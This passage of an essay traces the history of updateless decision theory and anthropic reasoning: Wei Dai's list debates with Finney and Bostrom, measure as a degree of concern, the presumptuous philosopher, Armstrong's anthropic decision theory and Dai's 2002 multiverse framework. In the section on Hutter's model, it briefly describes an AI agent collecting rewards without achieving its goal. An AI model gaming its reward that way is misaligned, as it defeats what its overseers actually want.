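where M is the probability that the mathematical intuition gives to E if the algorithm follows *f*. The agent finds the best policy, *f*\*, and returns *f*\*(X). The first part of the calculation doesn't involve the input at all, so an agent that remembers *f*\* never has to calculate another expected utility.

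One can defend UDT1 by giving it a different mathematical intuition, M. If M predicts that A will succeed on "1" and fail on "2", and that B will do the opposite, the copies choose different letters and collect the $20. But whoever designs M has to know the solution already, because a general method for reasoning about programs would have no reason to prefer this pattern to the reverse.

The disadvantage of UDT1.1 is the number of policies it must compare. With two possible outputs and 10 possible inputs, there are 1,024 policies, and with 100 inputs there are about 10^30, while UDT1 compares only two outputs in either case. A real agent would need a shortcut. UDT1.1 also coordinates only instances of the same algorithm. It doesn't guarantee that a different agent will choose the same policy or break ties the same way, so it doesn't solve the harder problems of cooperation that Dai had raised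 in 2009.

### The independence axiom again

The axiom came up again in March 2026. The usual defence of it uses a 1988 result by Peter Hammond, who showed that you must obey the axiom if you always carry out your plans and, at every stage, consider only what can still happen. If you accept the second condition but break the axiom, you may prefer one option when planning and another when the time comes. Somebody can then charge you for switching to the first and again for switching back.

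*On The Independence Axiom* (2026), a LessWrong post, argues that you can avoid this trap by giving up Hammond's second condition and keeping to the plan. The philosopher Edward McClennen called this resolute choice, and it is close to what an updateless agent does. The post also quotes a 2022 comment by the decision theorist Scott Garrabrant. As far as Garrabrant knew, every argument for utility assumes that when you observe something, you stop caring about the worlds where the observation went differently. He concluded that "the concept of expected utility maximization is a mistake".

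But an agent can be updateless and still obey the axiom. In counterfactual mugging, paying $100 after heads doesn't violate the axiom, even though you would rather keep it. The axiom applies only if the outcome after tails is the same whatever you do after heads, and here it isn't, because Omega pays the $10,000 only to someone who would give the $100. An agent that compares policies by their average payoff obeys the axiom, but applies it to policies rather than to what is left after an observation.

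Dai joined the discussion on 15 March with a comment that linked to *Towards a New Decision Theory*, where the utility function covers whole lists of histories. That function allows a real violation, as a modified vaccine game shows. Suppose nobody copies you, and button C gives you vaccine A if a coin lands heads and vaccine B if it lands tails. If only one outcome of the toss is real, all three buttons give you a 50% chance of protection. If both outcomes happen in different universes, and you want a version of you to survive in at least one of them, button C guarantees it and the other two don't.

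Finney would have said that the two cases should lead to the same choice, because nobody inside either universe can tell them apart. UDT1 and UDT1.1 allow different choices but don't require them. Both rules still average over logical uncertainty in the ordinary way, so they satisfy the axiom in that part of the theory, which Dai had called a temporary placeholder.

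## Measure as a degree of concern

In UDT1, the weight of each universe is part of the agent's preferences. Finney and Schmidhuber had treated it as a fact about the universe that people could get wrong. Dai moved from their view to his own on the "everything" list between March 1998 and December 2001 by asking what the weights are for.

On 15 March 1998, Dai asked on what basis we choose a theory of probability, and whether probability has any meaning outside decision theory. He thought it had none, so the question became how to choose a decision theory. Testing a decision theory scientifically, by checking its predictions about how agents behave, would be circular, because judging predictions requires probability, which on this view is part of decision theory.

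Finney suggested looking at evolution, since people are replicators whose instincts about probability developed over a long time. You could build a toy universe of evolving replicators and see which kinds of probability theory help them succeed. He saw nothing circular in using probability to study evolution, because probability works in many areas, though perhaps not in the list's copying puzzles.

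Dai had also wondered whether we need one theory for how we should act and another for how other people do act. Finney didn't see why, since if we are like other people and follow our own theory, it should predict them too. His answer may explain where our habits come from, but Dai had asked which habits we should have. It also assumes that all the replicators compete in one universe.

### The bet of December 2001

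In *relevance of the real measure*, Dai (2001) turned the question into a bet. There are only two possible universes, A with a measure of 0.9 and B with a measure of 0.1. Their histories are identical until an experiment that comes out "a" in A and "b" in B. Before the experiment, you can bet $10 on "a" at even odds. You make the same decision in both universes, so if you accept, you win $10 in A and lose $10 in B.

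| How you weight the universes | A | B | Value of the bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| By their measure | 0.9 | 0.1 | +8 |
| The other way round | 0.1 | 0.9 | −8 |
| Only B matters | 0 | 1 | −10 |

The standard advice is to accept. Dai pointed out that this assumes you care more about universes with more measure. If you care only about B, you should refuse. He thought you could rationally refuse even if A had all the measure and B had none, because B would still have "some sort of platonic existence". Replying that most people behave roughly as if they used the real measure doesn't help, because "most" already means most by measure, and B might be full of people who ignore it.

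This had practical relevance to a debate on the list. Dai and Schmidhuber had been arguing about whether the real measure was Schmidhuber's Speed Prior, which gives less weight to universes that take longer to compute, or something more inclusive. Dai asked why they should argue about what the real measure is if people can ignore it when making choices.

Finney replied to Dai that the all-universes theory has to connect universes with experience as well as assign each universe a measure. It does so by making your chance of experiencing something proportional to its measure, and without this connection, measure would explain nothing. He compared Dai's example to an ordinary gamble in a single universe, with a 90% chance of "a" and a 10% chance of "b". Somebody could care only about what happens if "b" comes up, and bet accordingly. Finney thought this was rational in a sense but would lead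 to bad results in practice.

Dai replied that utility shouldn't depend only on your own experiences, because then everyone would endlessly rerun simulations of their favourite experiences. He thought it should depend on how your actions affect the multiverse as a whole, in which case it isn't clear why measure should decide how much each universe matters.

His other answer was about evolution. Suppose two people make ten $10 bets in a single universe where "a" comes up 90% of the time. On average, the one who always bets on "a" will end up $80 ahead and the one who always bets on "b" will end up $80 behind, so evolution would eliminate the second kind of person. But in Dai's example each outcome is certain in its own universe. The person who bets on "a" does well in A and badly in B, while the person who bets on "b" does the reverse, and each is better off in the universe they care about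 more. So Finney's evolutionary test might work in one universe, but it can't be used to choose between these two people.

Finney accepted some symmetry but thought measure broke it. He wrote that each of us is more likely to encounter the high-measure worlds "because that is what measure means". In his view, we effectively can't observe the others, so what we see will look the same as if there were only one world. He also doubted that making yourself happy by rerunning good experiences must be a mistake. He thought it might be the best thing to do, although it would leave you exposed to unexpected threats.

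Dai replied that you can care about things you will never observe. For example, people put a lot of effort into wills and foundations whose results they never see. This shows that a preference about B isn't absurd, but it doesn't answer Finney's claim that you will probably find yourself in A.

They also disagreed about an example of Finney's in which we simulate two worlds with conscious inhabitants. We can't give one world a measure of 0.9 and the other 0.1 just by typing in the numbers, because that wouldn't affect anybody's life. Finney took this to show that measure must be more than a label. He thought running one simulation nine times as often might work, but he found the assumptions behind this just as arbitrary as giving measure the right properties directly. Dai answered that the inhabitants wouldn't notice the extra runs either, and that it wasn't obvious why they should care nine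 times as much about one world just because somebody had run it nine times as often.

By then Dai had proposed an alternative to what he called the list's "standard model". In his proposal, all possible universes exist, but there is no objective measure on them. Each person's utility function instead includes a subjective, arbitrarily chosen measure of how much they care about each universe. A theory of everything is then a guide to acting, given that measure. For instance, someone who adopts the Speed Prior should act as if they expect large-scale quantum computing to be impossible. Dai concluded that a measure has no meaning until it is used in someone's preferences.

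George Levy, another list member, gave a darker example of how values affect what someone should do. A person who cares only about their own survival can ignore every universe in which they die, provided some version of them always survives. They might then live in leisure and arrange to be killed whenever their lottery ticket loses. A person who also cares about their family should buy life insurance and work overtime.

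The dispute is about whether anything is left to know once you know that one version of you will see "a" and another will see "b". Finney thought there was also a fact about which result you should expect to see. If he is right, Dai's proposal leaves that fact out. But people wouldn't necessarily have to weight universes by it when choosing, and in the 2007 argument about the mad scientist's die, Finney agreed that somebody might sensibly ignore it.

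### Why choices can't settle it

You can't settle the matter by watching what people choose, because a probability and a degree of concern have the same effect. Suppose you give universe *i* a probability of *p*ᵢ, and an act *a* has a result there worth *u*ᵢ(*a*). The expected utility of *a* is

EU(*a*) = Σ *p*ᵢ × *u*ᵢ(*a*).

Now take any other set of positive weights, *q*ᵢ, that add up to one, and multiply each utility by *p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ. The total becomes

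Σ *q*ᵢ × (*p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ) × *u*ᵢ(*a*) = Σ *p*ᵢ × *u*ᵢ(*a*).

Every act has the same value as before, so the two agents always make the same choices. In Dai's bet, one person might give A a probability of 0.9 and value a dollar equally in both universes. Another might think A and B equally likely but value a dollar at 1.8 in A and 0.2 in B. For the second person, the bet is worth 0.5 × 1.8 × 10 − 0.5 × 0.2 × 10 = 8, the same as for the first.

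Evidence doesn't help either, because if both people learn something that rules out half the universes, they drop the same terms from the sum, and the remaining terms are still equal.

In everyday life we can separate how likely you think something is from how much you care about it. If you pay a lot for an umbrella, you may think rain is likely, or you may just hate getting wet. I can find out which by offering you a cash bet on the weather, because I assume a dollar is worth about the same to you in the rain as in the sun. For a bet about whole universes, I would have to assume that you care equally about a dollar in each of them, and Dai denied that you have to. He used the same exchange in the framework for multiverse decisions that he posted in August 2002.

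The algebra doesn't support Dai's view over objective measure, though, because the same weights can be read either as concerns or as beliefs.

Philosophers of physics have a similar problem with the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every outcome of a measurement happens in some branch. In April 2002 Dai recommended to the list a paper in which the physicist David Deutsch tried to derive quantum probabilities from decision theory. Greaves (2003), in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, argued that a believer in many worlds needs only "a particular rationality principle", not chance, ignorance or uncertainty about what they will experience. This is close to Dai's position but leaves less freedom. If rationality requires a certain weighting of the branches, somebody who cares only about an improbable branch is making a mistake, whereas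 for Dai they merely have unusual values.

### Four meanings of probability

Dai's own argument was that every other account is arbitrary in a worse way. In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, a LessWrong post of 11 December 2009, he listed four interpretations that he had considered or held at some time:

| What a world's probability measures | Dai's objections |
|---|---|
| How likely it is to be the only real world | It seems arbitrary which world gets to be real. Most possible worlds are lifeless, so we would have to be very lucky to be alive. |
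| How likely I am to be in it, if all worlds are real | Before I observe anything, I have no reason to favour any world, but the weights can't all be equal. |
| How real it is | It seems arbitrary which worlds are more real, and we know nothing about how they got that way. |
| How much I care about it, if all worlds are real | It seems arbitrary which worlds I care about, and this adds another hard problem to the subject of values. |

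Your starting probabilities should represent total ignorance, yet any particular set of numbers contains some information. For example, anybody who looked at the weights in a universal distribution could work out which programming language you had used, and total ignorance gives you no reason to choose one language over another.

Dai also considered an answer much like the one Finney gave in 1998, that evolution may have built useful starting probabilities into our genes. But he argued that we can trust them only to the extent that evolution works like updating on evidence, and then we have to ask what probabilities evolution started from. Those starting probabilities would also have to represent total ignorance. He therefore leaned towards treating probabilities as degrees of concern, because people are "allowed" to have arbitrary values.

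One reader asked whether the difference between a creationist and an atheist was then only a matter of taste, and why people shouldn't choose a "wishful thinking" prior, which gives weight only to worlds where everything turns out as they want. A defender of the view replied that people don't choose their values for convenience, just as they don't change their utility functions to give everything infinite utility. The defender then asked whether the reader, given a watertight proof that all possible worlds are real, would put all their money into lottery tickets. If not, the defender said, perhaps the reader already cared more about simple worlds.

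The reader thought this was a good point but still wanted to know what they would actually experience. They had tried wishful thinking when they were younger, and it hadn't worked. They argued that if it works in some worlds, they now have evidence that they don't live in one of them.

Suppose a $1 lottery ticket wins $5 million in one world out of every ten million. If you weight these worlds equally, the ticket loses 50 cents on average. If you care only about the winning worlds, it gains $4,999,999. Dai's account doesn't make the second attitude irrational. He can only say that hardly anybody has this attitude, which is a claim about human psychology. Your memories of failed wishes don't refute this attitude either, because people with different memories exist in other worlds.

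### The presumptuous philosopher

Once weights are part of your values, disagreements about which observer you are become disagreements about values too. The standard example is one Bostrom meant as an objection to SIA. In 2100, physicists have only two candidate theories left and no reason to favour either. T1 implies a trillion trillion observers, and T2 implies a trillion times as many. A simple experiment would decide between them, but a philosopher who accepts SIA tells the physicists not to bother, since T2 is already about a trillion times more likely.

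According to the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*, Dai started a thread called "SIA and the presumptuous philosopher" on 13 August 2002, two days after he posted his framework. He treated the presumptuous philosopher problem as one of making decisions without knowing which observer-moment you are at. He gave a fuller answer in *Torture vs Dust vs the Presumptuous Philosopher* on 3 September 2009, three weeks after publishing UDT1.

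Dai supposed that the experiment costs $1. If you skip it and assume T2, but T1 is true, you build a power plant that blows up and kills somebody. Everyone who exists faces the same choice. An agent using UDT1 doesn't update on its own existence, so it leaves each theory's total weight at one half. But its algorithm runs about a trillion times more often in the T2 worlds.

Let D be the value of preventing one death, in dollars. If you add up the effects on everybody, skipping the experiment is worth

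½ × 10³⁶ × 1 − ½ × 10²⁴ × D,

so you should skip it if D is less than a trillion dollars. If you instead care about the average effect per person, skipping is worth ½ × 1 − ½ × D, and you should do the experiment unless you think a life is worth less than a dollar.

Someone who considers only the effects of their own choice and relies on anthropic probabilities gets the same thresholds. With SIA, the chance that T1 is true is about one in a trillion, so risking a death to save $1 looks worthwhile if D is below a trillion dollars. With SSA and a reference class that includes everyone, the two theories remain equally likely, so the threshold is $1. The disagreement about how many observers to expect thus becomes a disagreement about whether to add up people's interests or average them.

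Dai's title refers to Yudkowsky's question of whether it is worse to torture one person or to put a speck of dust in the eyes of an enormous number of people. The dollar corresponds to the speck, and the explosion corresponds to the torture. If you would refuse to trade a life for a trillion separate dollars, you have a moral reason to reject the philosopher's bet, whatever you think of SIA.

Dai saw three ways to respond. We can adjust our morality to fit our views about probability, do the reverse, or deny that the two should be so closely connected. He had "vacillated" between the first two. When he started from probability, he concluded that we should give people less weight if they are harder to specify, much as in UDASSA. When he started from morality, he concluded that the choice of starting probabilities might be more or less arbitrary.

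Some readers defended the philosopher. One pointed out that the known universe has kept getting bigger, so anyone who always bet on a larger one would have done well. Another replied that the steady-state theory implied a larger universe than the Big Bang theory and lost to it. The first reader's prediction holds only if it means that the universe will eventually turn out to be big in some way, which doesn't help physicists choose between two theories.

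Another reader compared the problem to checking in at one of two motels at random. One has 10 rooms and the other has 100, but you can't tell which is which. The chance that you are in the bigger one is 1/2, however many rooms it has. If a tourist office had instead filled both motels by sending guests to rooms at random, the chance would be 10/11. SIA treats existence as if it were assigned like the rooms in the second case, and the reader saw no reason to think it was.

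Another comment described an infinite series of theories in which Tₙ has a probability of 2⁻ⁿ and implies a trillion to the power of *n* observers. Multiplying the two, as SIA requires, gives each theory half a trillion times the weight of the one before. The total is infinite, so the weights can't be rescaled into probabilities. Turning SIA into a preference by adding up everyone's interests doesn't solve this problem, because the expected total is also infinite.

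Carlsmith (2021), in *SIA > SSA, part 4*, defended the philosopher without appealing to values. He argued that accepting this strange result resolves many other puzzles and that rejecting it leads to endless complications. If he is right, the translation into preferences is unnecessary because SIA is the better account of what to believe.

One reader of Dai's post rejected SIA for a different reason. This reader cared only about what happens in the actual world, not in any other mathematical structure, and so might as well update. Dai replied that anyone who expects offers like counterfactual mugging would want their future self to care about the outcome that didn't happen. Somebody else added that it is hard to say which world is "the actual one", because many versions of you may all think that theirs is, and you will never have enough data to tell exactly where you are.

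### Armstrong's anthropic decision theory

Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, worked out this approach in detail and called it the anthropic version of UDT. His main example is Sleeping Beauty, who wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails. Each time she wakes, she can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails, and the problem is to decide how much she should pay for it.

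Suppose she pays *x*. If she wants the largest total gain, she counts −*x* after heads and 2(1 − *x*) after tails. Her expected gain is ½(−*x*) + ½ × 2(1 − *x*), or 1 − 3*x*/2, so she should buy at any price below £2/3. If she treats her awakenings as separate people and cares about their average gain, she counts 1 − *x* only once after tails. The expected value is then ½ − *x*, so she should pay up to £1/2. You would expect the first price from somebody who accepts SIA and the second from somebody who accepts SSA.

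| What Sleeping Beauty cares about | Highest price |
|---|---|
| A cause unrelated to anyone's welfare | £2/3 |
| The total welfare of her copies | £2/3 |
| The average welfare of her copies | £1/2 |
| Herself, defined by her body | £2/3 |
| Herself, defined by her psychology | £1/2 |

Armstrong derives these prices using only the probability of the coin toss and three principles. The first is that an agent can commit itself to a future decision, provided the later self remembers the commitment and has the same preferences. The second is that how a problem came about doesn't matter if the agents, choices and results are the same. The third is that agents should make the same decisions in two problems if both offer the same possible joint decisions, with the same results for each agent. He needs the third principle only for selfish agents, and admits that causal decision theorists could object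 to it.

Armstrong also found a counterpart to the reference class problem. Suppose Sleeping Beauty cares about the average welfare of a population that includes Ω other people. The highest price she will pay is then 2(1 + Ω)/(4 + 3Ω), which is £0.50 if nobody else exists, about £0.57 with one other person, about £0.65 with ten, and approaches £2/3 as the population grows. In 1997 Bostrom had told Dai that outsiders would have the same effect on the sleeper's probabilities. Anyone who uses SSA has to explain why strangers in the reference class should affect their beliefs about a coin, while Armstrong only has to explain why strangers affect an average. That is easy to explain, though it may also be a reason not to care about averages.

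He treated the doomsday argument similarly. In the earlier example, either 10 or 1,000 people will ever live, with equal probability. Suppose one coupon pays £1 if there will be 1,000 people, and a second pays £1 if an unrelated fair coin lands heads. To someone who cares about the average amount per person, the first coupon is worth 0.5/1,000, or £0.0005. The second is worth 0.5 × (0.5/1,000 + 0.5/10), or about £0.025, roughly 50 times as much. This person bets as if humanity were likely to die out early, but only because a pound raises the average more when there are fewer people. Someone who cares about the total values the two coupons equally.

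In Armstrong's version of the presumptuous philosopher problem, the smaller universe contains one such philosopher and the larger contains a trillion trillion. If the philosophers care about everyone's total welfare, they should accept odds of a trillion trillion to one, because winnings in the larger universe multiply by the same factor. Armstrong says selfish philosophers should bet at even odds, but according to his own table, this holds only for those who define themselves by their psychology. A philosopher who identifies with a particular body, and is indifferent to worlds where that body never exists, should bet like a believer in SIA.

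For agents who aren't identical, Armstrong added the self-confirming linking, a belief about how two agents' decisions are related that comes true if both agents hold it. Two identical players decide alike whatever they believe, so the belief that they will decide alike is self-confirming and the belief that they will decide differently is not. An agent using anthropic decision theory adopts a self-confirming linking with any agent that would do the same. Sometimes several linkings are available and favour different agents. Armstrong set aside the question of how the agents should divide the gains, so the theory doesn't solve Dai's problems about cooperation.

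A February 2015 update to Reducing Suffering's *Anthropics without Reference Classes* takes a similar view. It calls most of the essay's earlier reasoning partly confused and recommends thinking of yourself as all your copies at once, which lets you use ordinary prior probabilities. Dai had proposed the same thing in June 2002 but gave it up a month later.

Armstrong's calculations show how people with given values should bet, but not that believers in SSA were averaging welfare all along. Most of them thought they were answering a factual question, and someone can accept every price in the table and still want to know whether the coin landed tails.

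### Did the problem only move?

In the comments on *Torture vs Dust vs the Presumptuous Philosopher*, one reader complained that UDT corrects some mistakes and then "pushes the buck to unspecified 'preference'". Dai replied that we can still learn something from the connection, since we could also learn about our preferences from a good argument for or against SIA. This is true, but Dai thereby concedes that the argument has to come from outside UDT.

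Another critic on LessWrong thought some of these questions must have definite answers. After many experiments that split you into several observers, you will remember seeing each result with some frequency. That frequency might depend on the thickness of the silicon in the computers running you, or only on the program, but surely it can't depend on your values.

Dai answered that from outside he could say which observers would remember which frequencies, and he didn't see what else there was to find out. He also gave an example in which remembered frequencies are a bad guide to action. In each round, an experimenter splits you into A, B and C. Each copy guesses "A" or "not A" before learning its label, and gets a serving of cake if it guesses correctly. The experimenter then deletes B and C and repeats this with A. After ten rounds, the only survivor remembers being A every time. But your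 copies get 20 servings in total if you always guess "not A", and only 10 if you always guess "A".

The critic replied that killing observers to change the frequencies was cheating. If somebody tosses a coin and kills you whenever it lands heads, the survivors remember only tails, yet you should have expected heads half the time. Counting everyone who learns a label in Dai's example, including those later deleted, gives A a frequency of 1/3, which fits the better guess. But as in the 1997 cloning puzzle, you first have to decide what to count.

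The disagreement is clearer in an example without deaths. In each round, you split into one person who sees red and two who see blue. If each person counts equally, nearly all the weight after 1,000 rounds belongs to people who remember about 667 blues. If red and blue instead get equal weight in each round, and the two people who see blue share theirs, nearly all the weight belongs to people who remember about 500 blues. Both groups exist under either rule, and their memories support different rules. The critic is right that you will remember some frequency, but to treat it as evidence for one of the rules, you have to assume that some fact determines which group you were likely to end up in, and Dai's account has no such fact.

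The critic replied that if every outcome happens somewhere, tossing an ordinary coin splits observers too, yet we see steady frequencies rather than chaos. A defender of UDT answered that some versions of us do see chaos, but they have so little measure that they hardly matter to our decisions. The critic then asked how a small brain could contain weights for the whole universe, and which part of it to adjust in order to win the lottery. The defender said that the weights describe what we ought to expect and aren't stored in anyone's head, so altering your brain can't change them, any more than it can change what is right. This answers the lottery objection, but if there are weights that everybody ought to use, measure is no longer the arbitrary choice that Dai proposed in 2001. The critic reasonably suspected that the defender had reintroduced objective measure under another name.

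Dai himself later wrote, in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, that treating rival approaches to anthropic reasoning as rival preferences "seems to sidestep the problem". He asked whether this treatment was correct and, if so, where the preferences were supposed to come from.

The most detailed reply came from a researcher working on infra-Bayesian physicalism, a mathematical theory of agents that are part of the physical world. Such agents behave in a well-defined way when somebody copies them, so preferences would not be needed to settle anthropic questions. But the behaviour is bizarre. Taken at face value, the theory may imply that experiences worse than death don't matter, and that only the best-off of your copies count. The researcher disliked this and considered two alternatives. One was to loosen the theory to allow more kinds of values, which may turn anthropic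 questions back into questions of preference. The other was to model people as standing outside the physical world they observe. They can then learn the correct anthropic theory by seeing which copy they turn out to be, even though the laws of physics don't settle it. This is very close to what the critic wanted from repeated splitting.

The researcher also thought that an agent's starting probabilities are subjective. Agents are likely to flourish in universes drawn from their own starting probabilities, so no set of probabilities is best everywhere. Dai had made almost the same argument against Finney in 2001. But in 2023, discussing how such agents should choose their starting probabilities for games with one another, he wrote that an answer like "it's subjective/arbitrary" would be "pretty unsatisfying".

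## What a choice changes if every universe exists

How much you care about each universe hardly matters if you can't affect any of them. In the spring of 1998, Dai couldn't see how to define what a choice affects. Normally its effects are the events that wouldn't have happened if you had chosen differently. Dai told Bostrom that this definition makes no sense if every possible universe exists. Seen from outside, each decision already turns out a certain way in each universe. There is no other "meta-universe" in which you choose differently, or make the same choice "with a different frequency or measure".

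Suppose you are deciding whether to give $100 to famine relief. If there is only one universe, you can compare how it would go with the gift and without it. If everything possible exists, both outcomes exist whatever you choose, along with versions of you who give and versions who don't. You can't increase the proportion who give either, because it is a fixed feature of the whole, like the proportion of primes among the first thousand whole numbers.

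On 13 April, Bostrom asked in reply why there couldn't be a meta-universe where he made the choice with a different frequency or measure. Perhaps there could be one if something other than mathematics determines the measure. But in Tegmark's version of the hypothesis, the meta-universe already contains everything consistent, so a different one would have to leave out something possible or include something impossible. If measure depends on the lengths of programs in a given language, mathematics determines it too.

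Bostrom came closer to an answer elsewhere in the same message. In his coloured-card example, you need probabilities only because you can't work everything out. Dai later applied the same idea to choices, where you can seriously consider a whole that couldn't exist, as long as you haven't worked out that it's impossible.

### Choosing a branch

Before that, as Dai recalled in a comment on *List of Problems That Motivated UDT*, he tried the solution that a decision only selects the branch in which your consciousness continues. Everything that exists stays fixed, but you still have something to choose. He noted that this solution also more or less assumes quantum immortality, the idea that you will always find yourself in a branch where you survive.

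But such a choice helps nobody else. If you give the $100, your consciousness goes to the branch where people get fed, while the people in the other branch are as hungry as they would have been anyway. It is also hard to say who is left there, since somebody in that branch has your memories and remembers keeping the money.

Some list members doubted there was anything to explain. In April 2002, Hal Ruhl told Dai that he found it "impossible to support the concept of a decision". In his view, a universe reaches its next state by computation, or partly through random information from outside. Any impression that you are selecting the next state is itself part of a state that came about in one of these ways.

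Finney disagreed in a discussion on the Extropians list that June. He identified free will with the deterministic physical processes in the brain, a position philosophers call compatibilism. He argued that in a multiverse our actions change the probabilities of the various worlds, so preventing harm reduces the fraction of worlds where it occurs. This explains how a decision can be real even though physics determines it. But "reduces" means the fraction is smaller than it would otherwise have been, and Dai had asked what that comparison could mean.

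### Agents who haven't worked everything out

Dai had already asked how to reason about facts that are fixed but unknown. In *reasoning under computational limitations* (1999), he described a universe of 20 people. Ten of them have the numbers 0 to 9, one each. The other ten all have the 100!-th decimal digit of pi. (100! has 158 digits, so you can't calculate the answer.) You know only your own number and have to guess the digit. Whatever the digit is, 11 of the 20 people have it, so your own number seems the best guess, with a probability of 55%.

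Strictly speaking, ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this answer, because it requires you to be certain of anything that follows from what you know, and the digit follows from the definition of pi. Dai wanted to know which principles, if any, could justify the guess. Bostrom told Dai that you can use a person's subjective probability, which you find by asking what odds they would bet at. This is a way to measure someone's probabilities, but Dai had also asked how to arrive at them.

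The following month, the economist Barton Lipman published a paper modelling agents who are not logically omniscient, meaning that they don't know everything that follows from what they know. Dai (2002) recommended the paper to the "everything" list three years later, in *decision theory papers*. Lipman derives the possible states of the world from the agent's own preferences. An agent who can't tell whether a large number is prime can then have one state in which it is prime and another in which it isn't, although one of them is contradictory. The agent can still assign probabilities and utilities to both states and maximise expected utility as usual.

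### Goals inside the environment

A week later, Marcus Hutter suggested that the list discuss his own model of an ideal decision-maker. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (Hutter, 2000) represents an agent and its environment as two computers that exchange messages. The agent sends decisions, and the environment sends back information and rewards. The agent tries to collect as much reward as possible over some period. Hutter assumes only that the environment comes from a computable probability distribution, which the agent doesn't know. He told the list that logic plays no role in the version with unlimited resources.

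In this model, the environment is a program that takes decisions as input, so it is obvious how a decision can change the result. This works because the agent is outside the environment. If you are part of a universe, though, the universe's program computes your decision instead of receiving it as input.

Dai replied to Hutter on 25 April, objecting to the rewards. The agent presumably wants something other than a high number, so some part of the environment has to judge how well it is doing. Unless that part is as intelligent as the agent, the agent will find ways to get rewards without achieving anything, as drug abusers do. Assuming that the environment is intelligent enough shifts the problem to the environment without solving it.

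Dai wanted the agent to do the judging, and he wanted its goals to be about the internal state of the environment. His reason, which he also gave to Finney, was that people care about things they will never see. He expected this to be very difficult, because there was very little theory about the internal states of algorithms in general. UDT1's utility function has the form he was asking for, since it covers complete histories of programs, but it doesn't supply the missing theory.

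This made the question from 1998 more pressing. Hutter's agent only has to predict which messages will follow its decisions, while Dai's has to know how its decisions affect a universe that contains it. In July, Dai told Marchal that being inside a universe meant "being able to affect it through decisions and actions", which raised the problem of formalising causal relationships. He recommended *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* by the philosopher James Joyce.

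Finney read about 100 pages of Joyce's book on Dai's recommendation. He didn't see much connection with multiple universes, but he found the book useful for a paradox of Bostrom's. In the paradox, Adam wants a deer to come along so that he can eat it, and he resolves to have children with Eve only if it doesn't. Those children would found the entire human race, and Adam would then be very unlikely to find himself at its beginning, so he concludes that the deer will probably come. Finney answered that Adam's plan gives him evidence about the deer but doesn't cause it to come. However, the same distinction gives people a reason to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Joyce accepts this, even though he concedes that those who take both get less money. Finney had always favoured taking one box, but he thought Joyce made a pretty good case for taking both.

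### The framework of August 2002

According to the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*, Dai posted "a framework for multiverse decision theory" on 11 August 2002. The framework adds two kinds of ignorance to Joyce's theory. Following Lipman, Dai lets the agent be ignorant of logical facts. The agent may also not know which universe or observer-moment it is in.

Dai thought the first kind of ignorance was essential, because a logically omniscient agent in a multiverse of all consistent universes could make no decisions. He gave the argument in a single sentence, but one can fill in the steps:

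1. The multiverse contains every logically consistent universe and nothing else, so logic alone settles what it contains.
2. Its contents include everybody's decisions, including yours.
3. If you are logically omniscient, you know everything that logic settles, so you already know your decision.
4. To evaluate any other option, you would have to ask what the multiverse would be like if you took it. But you know that this is a contradiction, and anything follows from a contradiction.

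The option you won't take would therefore both make you rich and ruin you, so you can't compare your options. An agent with limited reasoning ability can't see this contradiction, so it can still give each option a probability and a value.

One might object to the second step that the multiverse contains people with your memories who accept an offer and others who refuse it, so you could know all about them without knowing which one you are. But then you would only be waiting to find out which one you are, rather than deciding whether to accept.

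To use the framework, you pick a candidate strategy, *a*, and suppose that everyone you might be follows it. You then ask whether you could do better by switching to another strategy, *a*′, while the others keep to *a*. The expected utility of *a*′ is

EU(*a*′) = Σ<sub>*s*</sub> Σ<sub>*m*</sub> Σ<sub>*c*</sub> P(*s*) × Pm<sub>*s*</sub>(*m*) × Pc<sub>*s*</sub>(*c*) × *u*<sub>*s*′</sub>(*m*′), where ⟨*s*′, *m*′⟩ = *c*(*m*, *a*′).

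If no *a*′ scores higher than *a* itself, *a* is an equilibrium and passes the test.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A | The set of possible strategies, including *a* and *a*′ |
| *s* | A complete description of the multiverse, from a set S. Exactly one description is true, and the others may be contradictory. |
| P(*s*) | How probable you think *s* is, supposing that everyone you might be follows *a* |
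| *m* | An observer-moment you might be at if *s* is true, from a set M<sub>*s*</sub> |
| Pm<sub>*s*</sub>(*m*) | The probability that you are at *m* if *s* is true |
| *c* | A consequence function, from a set C<sub>*s*</sub>. It takes *m* and *a*′ and returns *s*′ and *m*′. |
| *s*′ | What *s* would be if *m* alone switched to *a*′ |
| *m*′ | The observer-moment in *s*′ that corresponds to *m* |
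| Pc<sub>*s*</sub>(*c*) | The probability that *c* is the true consequence function if *s* is true |
| *u*<sub>*s*′</sub>(*m*′) | The utility of *s*′ being true if you are *m*′ |

For example, suppose there are two universes, and in each somebody with your present state of mind is deciding whether to open a canal gate. In universe 1, opening it waters your crops, which is worth 10 to you. In universe 2, it floods them, and you lose 4 if the canal bank is strong and 30 if it is weak. You could work out the bank's strength from the laws of physics and the arrangement of the soil, both of which you know, but you don't have time. You give a 3/4 probability to the bank being strong.

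Take "leave the gate shut" as the candidate, with a value of 0. You have two descriptions to consider. In both of them everyone leaves the gate shut, but the bank is strong in one and weak in the other. One of these descriptions contradicts the laws of physics, and you don't know which. You are equally likely to be in either universe, and there is only one consequence function, so its probability is 1. Switching to "open" then gives:

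| Description | Where you are | P(*s*) × Pm<sub>*s*</sub>(*m*) | Utility if you open | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong bank | Universe 1 | 3/8 | +10 | +3.75 |
| Strong bank | Universe 2 | 3/8 | −4 | −1.50 |
| Weak bank | Universe 1 | 1/8 | +10 | +1.25 |
| Weak bank | Universe 2 | 1/8 | −30 | −3.75 |

The total is −0.25, so leaving the gate shut passes the test. Opening it fails, because if everyone opens it, you gain 0.25 on average by leaving it shut instead. If you then think a little longer and raise the probability of a strong bank to 4/5, opening the gate is worth 0.40 and passes instead. Neither universe has changed, but your opinion about what follows from the laws of physics has.

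The framework also supports taking only the closed box in Newcomb's problem if the predictor simulates you in so much detail that you might be the simulation. You are equally likely to be the real player or the simulated one, and either way you want the real player to get the most money. If both versions take only the closed box, the player gets $1 million. If you alone switch to taking both boxes, the player gets nothing if you are the simulation and $1,001,000 if you are real, or $500,500 on average. Taking one box therefore passes. If both versions take both boxes, the player gets $1,000. Switching alone to one box raises that to $500,500 on average, so taking both boxes fails.

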